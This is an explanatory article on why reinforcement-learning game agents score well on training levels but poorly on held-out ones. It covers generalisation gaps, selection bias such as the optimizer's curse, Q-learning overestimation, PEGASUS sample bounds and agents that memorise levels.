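# Why game-playing agents score well in training and fail on new levels: in-sample and out-of-sample evaluation in reinforcement learning

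## Training score, fresh-data score and the score of random play

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Games suit this method because a computer can play them millions of times and the score is already a number.

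An agent trained for a long time on a fixed set of game levels often plays them almost perfectly. On new levels, the same agent may do much worse, sometimes no better than a program that presses buttons at random. Statisticians have long distinguished in-sample performance, measured on the data that shaped a model, from out-of-sample performance, measured on data that did not. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this distinction late, and applying it to games requires some care in defining what counts as a piece of data.

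### A maze and its vocabulary

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) uses small grid mazes. The agent looks for objects with positive reward and avoids those with negative reward. The best possible total in every maze is 2.1 points, and the agent loses a point if it runs out of time.

An agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. The goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The policy is often a neural network that gives each available action a probability, say 0.7 for going up and 0.2 for going left. A tester must choose whether to draw actions with those probabilities or always take the most probable one (the greedy choice). This decision is the *action rule*, and it can change the result considerably.

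An *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward collected in it. Many training algorithms give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, but researchers usually report the unweighted sum. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of testing practice on Atari games, defines an agent's score this way.

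A program generates each maze, or *level*, by making random choices about walls and objects. A number called the *seed* fixes those choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. The supply of levels is practically endless. CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019), has more than four billion seeds. If a developer picks 200 seeds and trains an agent only on those, the resulting 200 levels are the *training levels*. *Held-out levels* come from seeds that influenced neither the training nor the choice between finished agents. The second condition is easy to break. If someone compares ten agents on a set of levels and keeps the best one, those levels are no longer held out for that agent.

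### The scores in symbols

Let D be the source of levels, meaning the generator together with its settings. Let R(π, ℓ) be the expected return of policy π on level ℓ. An expectation is necessary even for a single level, because the policy may draw its actions at random and the game may contain chance events of its own. The *true value* of the policy is its expected return over everything the source can produce:

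J(π) = E[R(π, ℓ)], with ℓ drawn at random from D

Nobody can play four billion levels, so J(π) has to be estimated from a sample. With n training levels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ and m held-out levels ℓ′₁, …, ℓ′ₘ, the *in-sample score*, the *out-of-sample score* and the *generalisation gap* are:

In(π) = [R(π, ℓ₁) + … + R(π, ℓₙ)] / n

Out(π) = [R(π, ℓ′₁) + … + R(π, ℓ′ₘ)] / m

Gap(π) = In(π) − Out(π)

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap this way, as the training score minus the test score. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no practice on the test levels before the test.

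Out(π) is a more trustworthy estimate of J(π) than In(π). The held-out levels had no influence on π, so ordinary sampling theory applies to Out(π). *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard error bound for a policy fixed in advance, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. In a game whose returns lie between 0 and 10, with one episode on each level, the error is at most 4.3 points with ten levels, 1.4 with a hundred and 0.14 with ten thousand, each with 95% confidence. The bound does not apply to In(π), because training picked π for doing well on the same n levels used to compute In(π).

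In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) fix a set of random "scenarios" in advance and score every candidate policy on them, which is in effect what training on a fixed list of seeds does. They prove that, with finitely many actions, the average over scenarios is close to the true value for all policies in a class at once, provided there are enough scenarios for the complexity of that class. Large neural networks form a very complex class, so a few hundred levels may be far too few.

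The n in these formulas counts levels, and people sometimes take comfort from the wrong number. Suppose a tester draws n levels at random and plays each of them k times. The variance of the resulting average is

B/n + W/(n·k)

where B measures how much the policy's expected return differs from level to level, and W how much the return differs between plays of the same level. Extra plays shrink the W term and leave B/n exactly where it was. Take a policy that always solves half of all mazes and never solves the other half. In about one random sample of ten mazes out of six, at least seven are mazes it can solve, and it will look like a 70% player or better however long the tester keeps going. A million plays of ten levels are still ten levels. For training the consequences are harsher, since the agent can adapt to the ten: Zhang and colleagues trained agents on ten mazes for up to about a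 billion steps, and these reached the best possible training reward and played new mazes badly.

The gap between the training score and the fresh-data score also needs a reference point. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the sixteen-game Procgen suite, reports that the gap in some games is small only because the agent plays both sets of levels poorly. The reference point is the *random floor*, the measured average return of a policy that picks every action uniformly at random, on the same levels and with the same test code. Zero can't replace this measurement, because the time penalty in the maze game makes the expected return of random play negative.

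A game score is hard to interpret without the score of random play. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that agents trained on the Procgen game Heist averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels, where random play averaged 3.15. A score of 3 out of 10 on those held-out levels is therefore not evidence of partial skill. The gap between training and held-out scores is also hard to interpret alone, because it is about zero both for a policy that plays at random everywhere and for one that has mastered the game.

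### New draws and deliberate changes

"New levels" can mean two different things. In the simpler case, the tester runs the same generator with the same settings but fresh seeds. For example, RandomMazes, a game from Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, generates square mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide, and a same-source test draws new mazes from that range. If the agent does worse on them than in training, by more than chance would explain, the cause is that it learned from a finite sample.

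In the other case the tester changes something on purpose. The test mazes might be 40 cells wide, or have different colours, or contain objects whose rewards have switched sign. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classifies such changes by the part of the environment they touch, for instance what the agent observes or how the environment responds to its actions. Call the changed source D′ and the policy's true value there J′(π). The drop from the training score then splits into two pieces:

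In(π) − J′(π) = [In(π) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J′(π)]

The first bracket is the effect of the finite sample, which Wang and colleagues call "intrinsic" error and liken to overfitting in ordinary machine learning. The second is the effect of the change, which they call "external" error and liken to transfer learning, where a model moves to a related but different task. The training score and the score on changed levels are not enough to tell how much of the drop belongs to each bracket. Also testing on new levels from the same source as the training levels can separate the two.

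The labels are not quite settled. Wang and colleagues count the error on the CoinRun test as mostly external, although Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues state that their training and test levels come from the same distribution. Both descriptions are defensible, because every other seed is a departure from the source if the source is defined as only the few hundred training seeds. It seems more useful to classify the test by its generator, and call it a same-source test if the same procedure with the same settings produced both sets.

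Hand-made levels are harder to separate cleanly into training and fresh data. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark of 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, with 11 kept for testing. The test levels are chosen at random, but only from zones with more than one level, so they mostly reuse objects and textures from training in new layouts. The agent can also practise on each test level for a million time steps, so the benchmark's main score measures how fast the agent learns there, not how well a policy plays without further training.

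Failure on changed levels is weaker evidence of a fault in training than failure on new draws, because the training levels may not have taught what the changed levels require. For example, training on small mazes may not teach an agent what to do in a huge one. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to design cases where success on the new levels is impossible without prior knowledge of them.

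### Testing on the training game

For most of the history of reinforcement learning, studies usually trained and tested an agent on the same fixed environment, as *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts. Nichol and colleagues complained that the field tended to "train on the test set". This would have been an elementary mistake in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples such as photographs with captions. Researchers there routinely set some of the examples aside for testing.

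Researchers had reasons for this custom. Often the fixed game was the whole task. If a program only has to play one game, always from the same starting position, the source contains a single level, so In(π) and J(π) are the same quantity and the gap is zero by definition. Researchers also expected agents to keep learning for as long as they ran, with no separate test phase after training. Machado and colleagues still recommended in 2017 that researchers report average performance during training, partly to favour agents that improve steadily.

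Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues wrote in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that overfitting to data was "typically not a concern" in the field, because a simulator can produce fresh data for every evaluation. They worried more about designers who tune a learning algorithm to a familiar benchmark. In the extreme case, the designer builds in the optimal policy and beats every competitor that actually learns. They proposed testing on many environments drawn from a distribution.

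The argument about fresh data is correct when the simulator draws from the whole source. One of the CoinRun agents met a new level in every episode, about two million in all, and could not have overfitted to any small group of them. The argument fails when the simulator keeps repeating the same few levels, because a new episode then seldom brings a new level. Atari games were close to the worst case because the emulator was fully deterministic, so an agent could score well by replaying a memorised sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that does essentially this. By an earlier count, it had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. When they made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308.

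Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues imitated the Atari arrangement in Procgen by always presenting levels in the same order. Their agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Tests with the order randomised showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

A practical obstacle probably delayed the change as well. In supervised learning the examples stay fixed as the model changes, but in reinforcement learning the policy determines which situations the agent meets. As Wang and colleagues point out, every update therefore changes the distribution of episodes, which makes it awkward to divide recorded episodes into training and test sets. Seeds are easy to divide, and generated levels made this possible on a large scale. Some earlier work had split whole games. The original Atari benchmark of 2013 used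 a few training games to choose an algorithm's settings and kept the rest for testing, but later researchers followed this practice inconsistently. Splitting is harder outside games. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm meant to control a physical system, with no set of other physical systems to try it on first. The paper also finds no established counterpart to cross-validation, in which different parts of a supervised-learning dataset take turns as the test set.

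A high training score can be misleading in four ways. Someone who tries many policies and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that was lucky on the training levels. An agent can memorise what to do in each training level and learn little about the game in general. The training levels may reward the intended behaviour and some rival behaviour equally, so the score would be the same whichever one the agent learned. And even the best possible policy for the training levels can be a bad choice for an agent that does not know what kind of level it is facing.

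## How picking the best-scoring policy rewards luck

Luck can inflate the top score among many policies simply because that score is the largest of several noisy numbers, even when no neural network or learning is involved.

The proof takes two lines. Suppose N policies have true values J₁, …, J_N, and the training levels give them scores X₁, …, X_N that are correct on average, so that E[Xᵢ] = Jᵢ. Then, for every i,

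max(X₁, …, X_N) ≥ Xᵢ

E[max(X₁, …, X_N)] ≥ E[Xᵢ] = Jᵢ

The second line holds for every policy, including the best one, so the expected top score is at least the highest true value. The winning policy's true value can't exceed that, so on average its score is at least as high as its true value. The inequality is strict whenever the best policy has some chance of scoring below another. Each policy's score is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes from using the scores to choose. The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent.

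### A thousand coin guessers

Suppose a game has 20 training levels, each a fair coin flip, and a policy earns a point for each flip it guesses correctly. 1,000 policies compete, each a fixed list of random guesses. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so every policy has a true value of 50%, the random floor.

A policy that guesses at random has about a 1 in 776 chance of calling at least 17 of 20 coin flips correctly. Among 1,000 such policies guessing independently, the chance that at least one does this is 72%. The best of them gets 16.9 right on average, or about 85%, but on 20 fresh flips that same policy averages 10. The generalisation gap of about 35 percentage points comes entirely from picking the best scorer, since no policy adjusted its behaviour to the flips.

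A common approximation for the luck of the best of N equally good policies is

σ √(2 ln N / m)

where m is the number of levels and σ is the standard deviation of the score on one level, 0.5 for a coin. With 1,000 policies and 20 flips this comes to 0.42, which predicts a top score of 92%. That is clearly too high, because the formula is really an upper limit on the average, and the actual average approaches it slowly as N grows. With 2,000 flips the formula gives 54%, and the correct figure is about 53.6%.

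The formula still shows that luck shrinks with the square root of the number of levels but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. Going from a thousand policies to a million multiplies the expected luck by about 1.4. Even with this slow growth, luck can be large if there are enormously many candidates. For example, there are 1,048,576 possible lists of 20 guesses, and if all of them compete, one is certain to score 100%.

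A tester may want a guarantee rather than an average. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for a single policy fixed in advance. If scores on each level lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over m levels misses the true value by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The union bound extends this to many policies: the chance that at least one of N things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. So

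P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2N e^(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 policies, an error of 5 points (ε = 0.05) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to about 2,100 flips, less than three times the 738 needed for a single policy. Statisticians call it *uniform convergence* when all the scores are close to their true values at the same time. Selection can then do little harm, because the winning policy's score is within 5 points of its true value.

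### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example has three options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

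The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The figures in the table below come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding an error in their original simulation. Spacing is the distance between neighbouring true values, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Spacing of true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
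| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a spacing of 1, the original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22, which considerably understated how much the curse persists. Even when the choice is right about three times in four, the winner's estimate is still too high by half a standard deviation.

If all the scores are equally noisy and there is no other information, the top-scoring policy is still the best choice, but its score is likely to overstate its true performance. Unequal noise is worse because it also biases the choice. A policy tested on five levels is more likely to get an unusually high score by luck than one tested on five hundred, so comparing raw scores favours the policies that have been tested least.

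Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: pull each estimate towards what one would expect before seeing it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that an independent article published a year after theirs used a similar hierarchical analysis, in which the spread of all the estimates helps to correct each one. In the simplest version, with normally distributed values and noise, the corrected score is

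w · (score) + (1 − w) · (average score of all policies), with w = T / (T + σ²/m)

where T is the variance of the true values across policies. The coin guessers show how this works. Their 1,000 scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is exactly what chance alone would produce. That leaves nothing for T, so w is zero and the winner's 85% shrinks back to 50%. The correction is only as good as its assumptions, and a tester who can generate fresh levels has a simpler option.

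### Checkpoints, runs and settings

Nobody trains an agent by writing out a thousand random policies, but ordinary practice involves a lot of selection.

Picking the best-scoring policy can reward luck even within a single training run. Researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the one that scores best. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, trained agents on Atari games for 50 million steps, evaluated them every million steps, and reported the best policy from those evaluations, which gave them 50 candidates per run. Neighbouring checkpoints play alike, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than picking the best of 50 independent policies would, but the winning score is still biased upwards. Re-testing the chosen policy on the same levels corrects for lucky chance events during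 play but not for the policy happening to suit those levels, so a fair re-test needs new levels.

Selecting among runs is riskier, because the same algorithm can produce very different policies from different random seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports 250 training runs of DQN, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs ended with returns near 20, no better than random play, and the other 30% with returns near 250. The average was around 89, but hardly any run had a return near that.

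Suppose a researcher compares 48 settings of the algorithm, such as different learning rates, and runs each one three times. Suppose also that the settings make no difference, so each has the 70/30 distribution just described. The chance that a given setting gets three good runs is 0.3³, or 2.7%, but the chance that at least one of the 48 does is 73%. The researcher would then report a return of about 250 for a setting whose true average is 89, and might credit the learning rate for a result that was due to luck.

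Forty-eight settings is a realistic number, since Patterson and colleagues tried that many for each of their neural-network algorithms. To measure how often selection leads to a wrong ranking, they ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 10,000 papers. For each one, they used only some of those runs to pick the best setting for each algorithm and rank the four. With three runs per setting, 54% of the simulated papers had the wrong ranking on a task called CliffWorld and 47% on one called Acrobot. Thirty runs reduced this to 14% and 22%, and a hundred runs to 0% and 1%. The ranking was easier to get right on Cartpole, where 7% were wrong with three runs and none with ten. So selection inflates the winner's score and can also produce the wrong winner.

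An algorithm with more settings to try has more chances to score well by luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends, as a minimum, testing the same number of settings for every algorithm in a comparison. The paper also discusses a two-stage procedure, in which the researcher picks a setting and then reruns it with new seeds. This gives an unbiased score for that setting, but a second sweep over the settings would probably have picked a different one. To account for that uncertainty, the paper proposes repeating the whole sweep many times or, with less computation, simulating the repeats by resampling the recorded runs.

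Readers of many papers can't judge how much of this selection took place. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and that authors rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing. The same problem occurs when researchers tune other kinds of software. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017), an automatic tuning program that tried each setting on 10 or 100 seeds was slower than one that used a single seed, but the settings it chose performed better on 1,000 new seeds. Using a separate validation set to choose between candidates reduces the problem. The same precaution applies when developers choose between versions of a language model's harness, the software that connects the model to a game.

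### The maximum inside Q-learning

Some algorithms also select on noisy estimates internally, at every step of training. Q-learning is the best-known example. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the available actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The algorithm should use the value of the best action, but the maximum gives it the highest of several estimates, which is too high on average by the two-line proof.

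Van Hasselt used roulette to demonstrate the problem in *Double Q-learning* (2010). His agent could choose between 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates to all the actions, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. Decaying the learning rate more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, still far too high for a losing bet. The errors grow this large because each inflated estimate enters the targets for other estimates. With γ = 0.95, as in this experiment, a constant error of one dollar per update builds up to nearly twenty.

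Van Hasselt splits the experience at random into two halves and learns a separate set of estimates from each. One set is used to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. Because the second set wasn't used to choose the action, its estimate of that action's value is unbiased, just as 20 fresh flips give an unbiased score for the winning coin guesser. Van Hasselt proves that the method's average estimate never exceeds the highest true value, and that it is too low whenever there is some chance of choosing an inferior action, which is worth less than the best one.

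It was unclear how much this matters in a large neural network until van Hasselt, Guez and Silver studied DQN, which combines Q-learning with such a network. They compared its estimates with the returns it later collected and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's score fell when its estimates began to rise sharply. Their variant, Double DQN, picks actions with the current network and values them with an older copy. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

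The older copy of the network only partly corrects overestimation. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the copy shares most of the current network's errors. They trained two sets of estimates within one network, on different samples of experience. Overestimation fell in 42 games, and the overall score rose by 31%. Separating the two sets completely, with two networks and two stores of data, reduced overestimation further but made the agents play badly.

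Less overestimation doesn't always mean better play. If an agent overestimates every action by the same amount, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, and DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. Q-learning's maximum inflates the algorithm's estimates of future returns, whereas the bias in the coin example inflates the score a tester reads at the end, and both can affect the same agent.

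### Lucky challengers at backgammon

Selection can also make a policy worse over time if each winner becomes the starting point for the next contest. Pollack and Blair (1998) encountered this problem in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, using a very simple learning method. Their champion was a neural network that judged backgammon positions, with 3,980 weights that all started at zero. They made a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, had the two play some games, and replaced the champion if the challenger won more than half.

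Pollack and Blair's backgammon networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity". When two players are nearly equal, the outcome of a few games is mostly luck, and it may take hundreds of games to tell which player is better. A lucky novice could therefore replace a well-tested champion. Pollack and Blair called this the Buster Douglas Effect, after the boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990.

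Pollack and Blair's first change was to play the games in pairs, with the same dice seed in both games and the order of play reversed. Each network then got the rolls that its opponent had in the other game, so two identical networks would always win one game each. Pollack and Blair admit that the pairing is imperfect. Once the networks choose different moves, a roll that was good in one game may be bad at the same point in the other.

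Second, when a challenger succeeded, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's instead of replacing the champion, so one lucky result could do only limited harm. At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. By generation 20,000, the champion won about a third of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program. Then its performance began to falter, while challengers succeeded increasingly often.

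That looks odd, since a better champion should be harder to beat. Pollack and Blair argue that small changes to a good network mostly produce players that make the same moves, so the contests become closer and luck decides more of them. If the games were independent, a challenger with a 45% chance of winning each one would win at least three out of four 24% of the time, but at least seven out of eight only 1.8% of the time. Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five out of six after 10,000 generations and to seven out of eight after 70,000. The player at generation 100,000 won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL.

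The schedule's success was partly luck. The researchers had chosen its two dates by watching the first run, and the dates suited that run. When they repeated the experiment ten times with the same dates, only one of the ten players was competitive. Raising the requirement whenever challengers won more than 15% of contests instead worked for all ten.

### Searching on fixed random numbers

Paired dice make a comparison fairer because both players face the same luck. PEGASUS, Ng and Jordan's method, extends this so that every policy in a search faces the same luck. It uses a simulator that gets its randomness from a list of numbers between 0 and 1. If the rules give an outcome a probability of 1/3, for example, the simulator can produce it when the next number is at most 1/3. A *scenario* is a starting position plus a list of these numbers, drawn in advance. A policy gets the same return every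 time it is run on the same scenario.

A policy's average return on m such scenarios is a deterministic function of the policy, so a search for the highest average can't benefit from replaying a policy until it does well. But the search can still find a policy that happens to suit these m scenarios, which again raises the coin guessers' problem of how many scenarios are enough.

The union bound works for a finite list of policies, but it is useless for an infinite class, such as all settings of a network's weights, because N is infinite. A better measure is how many different behaviours the class can produce. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. A class of policies "shatters" a set of k situations if it contains a policy for each of the 2^k ways of assigning left or right to them. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set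 it can shatter.

There are infinitely many policies of the form "go right if your position is beyond c, otherwise left", one for each c. They can assign either action to a single position, but given two positions, none goes right at the nearer one and left at the farther one, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. A class with VC dimension d can produce at most (ek/d)^d different patterns of actions on k situations when k is at least d. This limit grows much more slowly than 2^k and can replace N in the union bound.

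In a game, the situations a policy meets depend on its earlier actions. Kearns, Mansour and Ng addressed this in 1999 with *trajectory trees*, which *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) explains. From the starting situation, the simulator draws one random next situation for each possible action, then does the same from each of those, and so on. Any policy follows a single path through the finished tree, and its return along that path is an unbiased estimate of its value. The same few trees can therefore score every policy in the class.

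With two actions and H steps, a tree contains about 2^H situations where a policy must choose. For 20 steps that is more than a million, so the trees take a lot of computation to build. The proof still works with such large trees because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of patterns. For m trees this logarithm is roughly d · (H ln 2 + ln(em/d)), which grows linearly with the length of the game. A PEGASUS scenario is in effect a compact way to store a tree, since it keeps only the list of random numbers, and only the path a policy takes has to be computed.

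Suppose a game has two actions and the policy class has VC dimension d. Then for any error ε and failure probability δ, a large enough m guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score of *every* policy in the class is within ε of its true value. The required m grows only polynomially with d, the size of the rewards relative to ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − γ). This bound does not involve the number of possible situations or the complexity of the game's rules. Ng and Jordan note that essentially the same result holds for any finite number of actions.

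The policy with the highest score is therefore nearly the best in the class. Its true value is at most ε below its score. Its score is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, which scores at most ε below its own true value. So the highest-scoring policy's true value is at most 2ε below the best policy's.

In practice, far fewer scenarios may be enough. Ng and Jordan tried the method on a 5×5 grid world with 65,536 possible policies, few enough to test every one. By the coin formula, they would need almost 3,000 scenarios to keep the error in every score within 5% of the range of returns, but they found good policies with surprisingly few. They also trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal one kilometre away, using 30 scenarios and a policy with only 30 adjustable weights. They trained ten policies this way and tested each on 50 rides, and the longest of the 500 rides was about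 1.07 km. Earlier work on the same simulator had reported riding about 7 km to reach the goal, and 1.7 km in the best trial.

### A game where no sample is large enough

A simple class of policies is not always safe, as a game in Ng and Jordan's appendix shows.

The player makes one decision in the game, choosing from infinitely many actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever action the player chooses, the game moves to a good state worth +1 or a bad state worth −1, each with probability one half, and then ends. Policy i always takes action i. Every policy has a true value of 0 because the two outcomes are equally likely under every action.

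There are infinitely many sets that consist of finitely many intervals between 0 and 1, with fractions as endpoints and a total length of exactly one half. These sets can be numbered U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. When the player takes action i, the simulator moves to the bad state if its random number p lies in Uᵢ and to the good state otherwise. Since Uᵢ has length one half, every action leads to each state with the correct probability of one half.

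Suppose we draw three scenarios with p = 0.12, 0.47 and 0.81. The set containing the intervals from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.8 has total length one half and includes none of these three values. This set must be on the list, and the policy with the set's number reaches the good state in all three scenarios, for a perfect score of 1. On fresh random numbers, the same policy reaches the bad state half the time and averages 0.

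The same construction works for three million scenarios. Finitely many points take up no length, so the intervals between them can always add up to one half. However many scenarios the tester draws, some policy in the class scores 1 on all of them, and the search will pick a policy like that, so more data never helps.

This would be impossible with only two actions. A policy that always takes action 1 or always takes action 2 would then depend on only two sets, U₁ and U₂, and a large enough sample would contain points from both. With infinitely many actions, for any pattern of wins and losses on the sample, some action produces it, even though each policy always takes the same action. The class of policies then behaves like the full collection of coin guessers, which has one member for every possible list of guesses.

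Ng and Jordan also point out that the problem disappears with a different simulator of the same game, one that moves to the bad state whenever p is at most 0.5. All the policies then get the same score on any given sample, and that score approaches 0 as the sample grows. The fault therefore lies in the simulator rather than the game. For infinite action sets, the *combination* of policy and simulator has to be simple. This combination is the set of ways in which the random numbers can turn into outcomes as the policy varies. Their main theorem restores the guarantee if this set is not too rich, as measured by a version of the VC dimension for numerical outputs, and if the outcomes and rewards do not change too abruptly.

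Ng and Jordan saw a mild version of the same effect in the grid world. When they scrambled the random numbers differently for each combination of position and action, without changing any probabilities, the search found somewhat worse policies from the same number of scenarios.

The counterexample does not apply directly to most video games, because they have a small, fixed set of actions. The guarantee is still weak for these games, mainly because large neural networks can have a very high VC dimension.

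## How an agent memorises its training levels

An agent can score well on its training levels by storing what works in each one. This may be as crude as a list of button presses or as subtle as a link inside a neural network between a blue background and a long level.

### Lists of button presses

In a deterministic game, an agent can score well by repeating a fixed list of actions. The Brute, which did well on the original Atari emulator, searches for such lists directly. It keeps a tree in which each node represents every action and screen in an episode so far. As Machado and colleagues explain, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a node to learn where it leads, because the result is always the same in a deterministic game. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the highest total reward reachable from each node. It then plays the best sequence found so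 far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

The actions alone determine the screens in these histories, so the screens add no information. The Brute never learns what a good position looks like, and it has no basis for choosing an action in a history it hasn't seen before.

*Frog Soup* (2025), a study of agents for the Atari game Frogger, describes a search that copies the game at every frame and tries each of the five available actions. Its developers learned only later that others had already used this technique, called the Brute. They estimate that it could let a policy with no real skill score between 32 and 36 in the deterministic game.

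Machado and colleagues use the name *sticky actions* for the random repeats that defeat this kind of play. The chance of a repeat at each step is the stickiness ς, which is 0.25 in their experiments. A memorised sequence then goes exactly to plan only if no repetition strikes at a moment when the sequence switches from one action to another. For a sequence with c switches, the probability of this is

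(1 − ς)^c

which is about 0.3% for 20 switches. One slip can ruin everything after it, because the remaining button presses come at the wrong place or time.

Machado and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50 million frames, once in the deterministic emulator and once with sticky actions. The table shows the average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
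|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost more than half its score in every game, while DQN's score changed little because it chooses its actions based on the screen image. Machado and colleagues wanted this difference, and one of their design goals was that the noise should not hinder algorithms that don't rely on determinism.

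An older remedy was to vary the start of the game, by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps or by starting it partway through a recorded human game. Neither stops a method like Brute, because the game is still deterministic after the start and the agent can memorise a separate list of actions for each starting point. In Freeway, doing nothing at the start has no effect.

*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, made sticky actions its default. They usually lowered the scores of learning agents somewhat, but Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN, still outscored it. So there is a good case for using sticky actions to detect blind action sequences. They are much less useful for detecting an agent that looks at the screen but has still memorised its levels.

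### Scenery that gives the level away

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that rely on parts of the screen unrelated to how the game works. Their first example comes from the *Sonic* benchmark, which rewards the agent for moving right through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score and timer in the corner, along with clouds and background textures.

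These features are useful in training because they track progress. Clouds drift backwards as Sonic runs forwards, and if a level plays out the same way every time, the timer shows roughly how far along the route he is. An agent that could see only the score and timer display still reached a training reward of 5,000. In effect, it could use the display as a clock to time its moves along a memorised route.

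Song and colleagues then trained agents with a black rectangle over the display. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The improvement looks real but modest. These agents also had a training reward of 5,000, so the display probably accounts for only a small part of the problem. The clouds and textures were still visible.

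To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues kept the rules of a task fixed and changed only what the agent sees. Each observation combines features that mean the same thing on every level with features that depend on the level. A stripped-down version of their linear example shows why training doesn't remove the second kind. Suppose the right action is a number equal to the hero's position x, and the screen gives two readings, x and c·x, where c is +1 or −1 depending on the level's scenery. The policy multiplies the readings by weights u and v and adds the results:

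action = u·x + v·(c·x) = (u + v·c)·x

On a single training level with c = +1, the policy plays perfectly with any weights that satisfy u + v = 1. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The two readings are identical on this level, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they end at u = v = 1/2. On a new level with c = −1, the policy's action is then (1/2 − 1/2)·x = 0, wherever the hero is.

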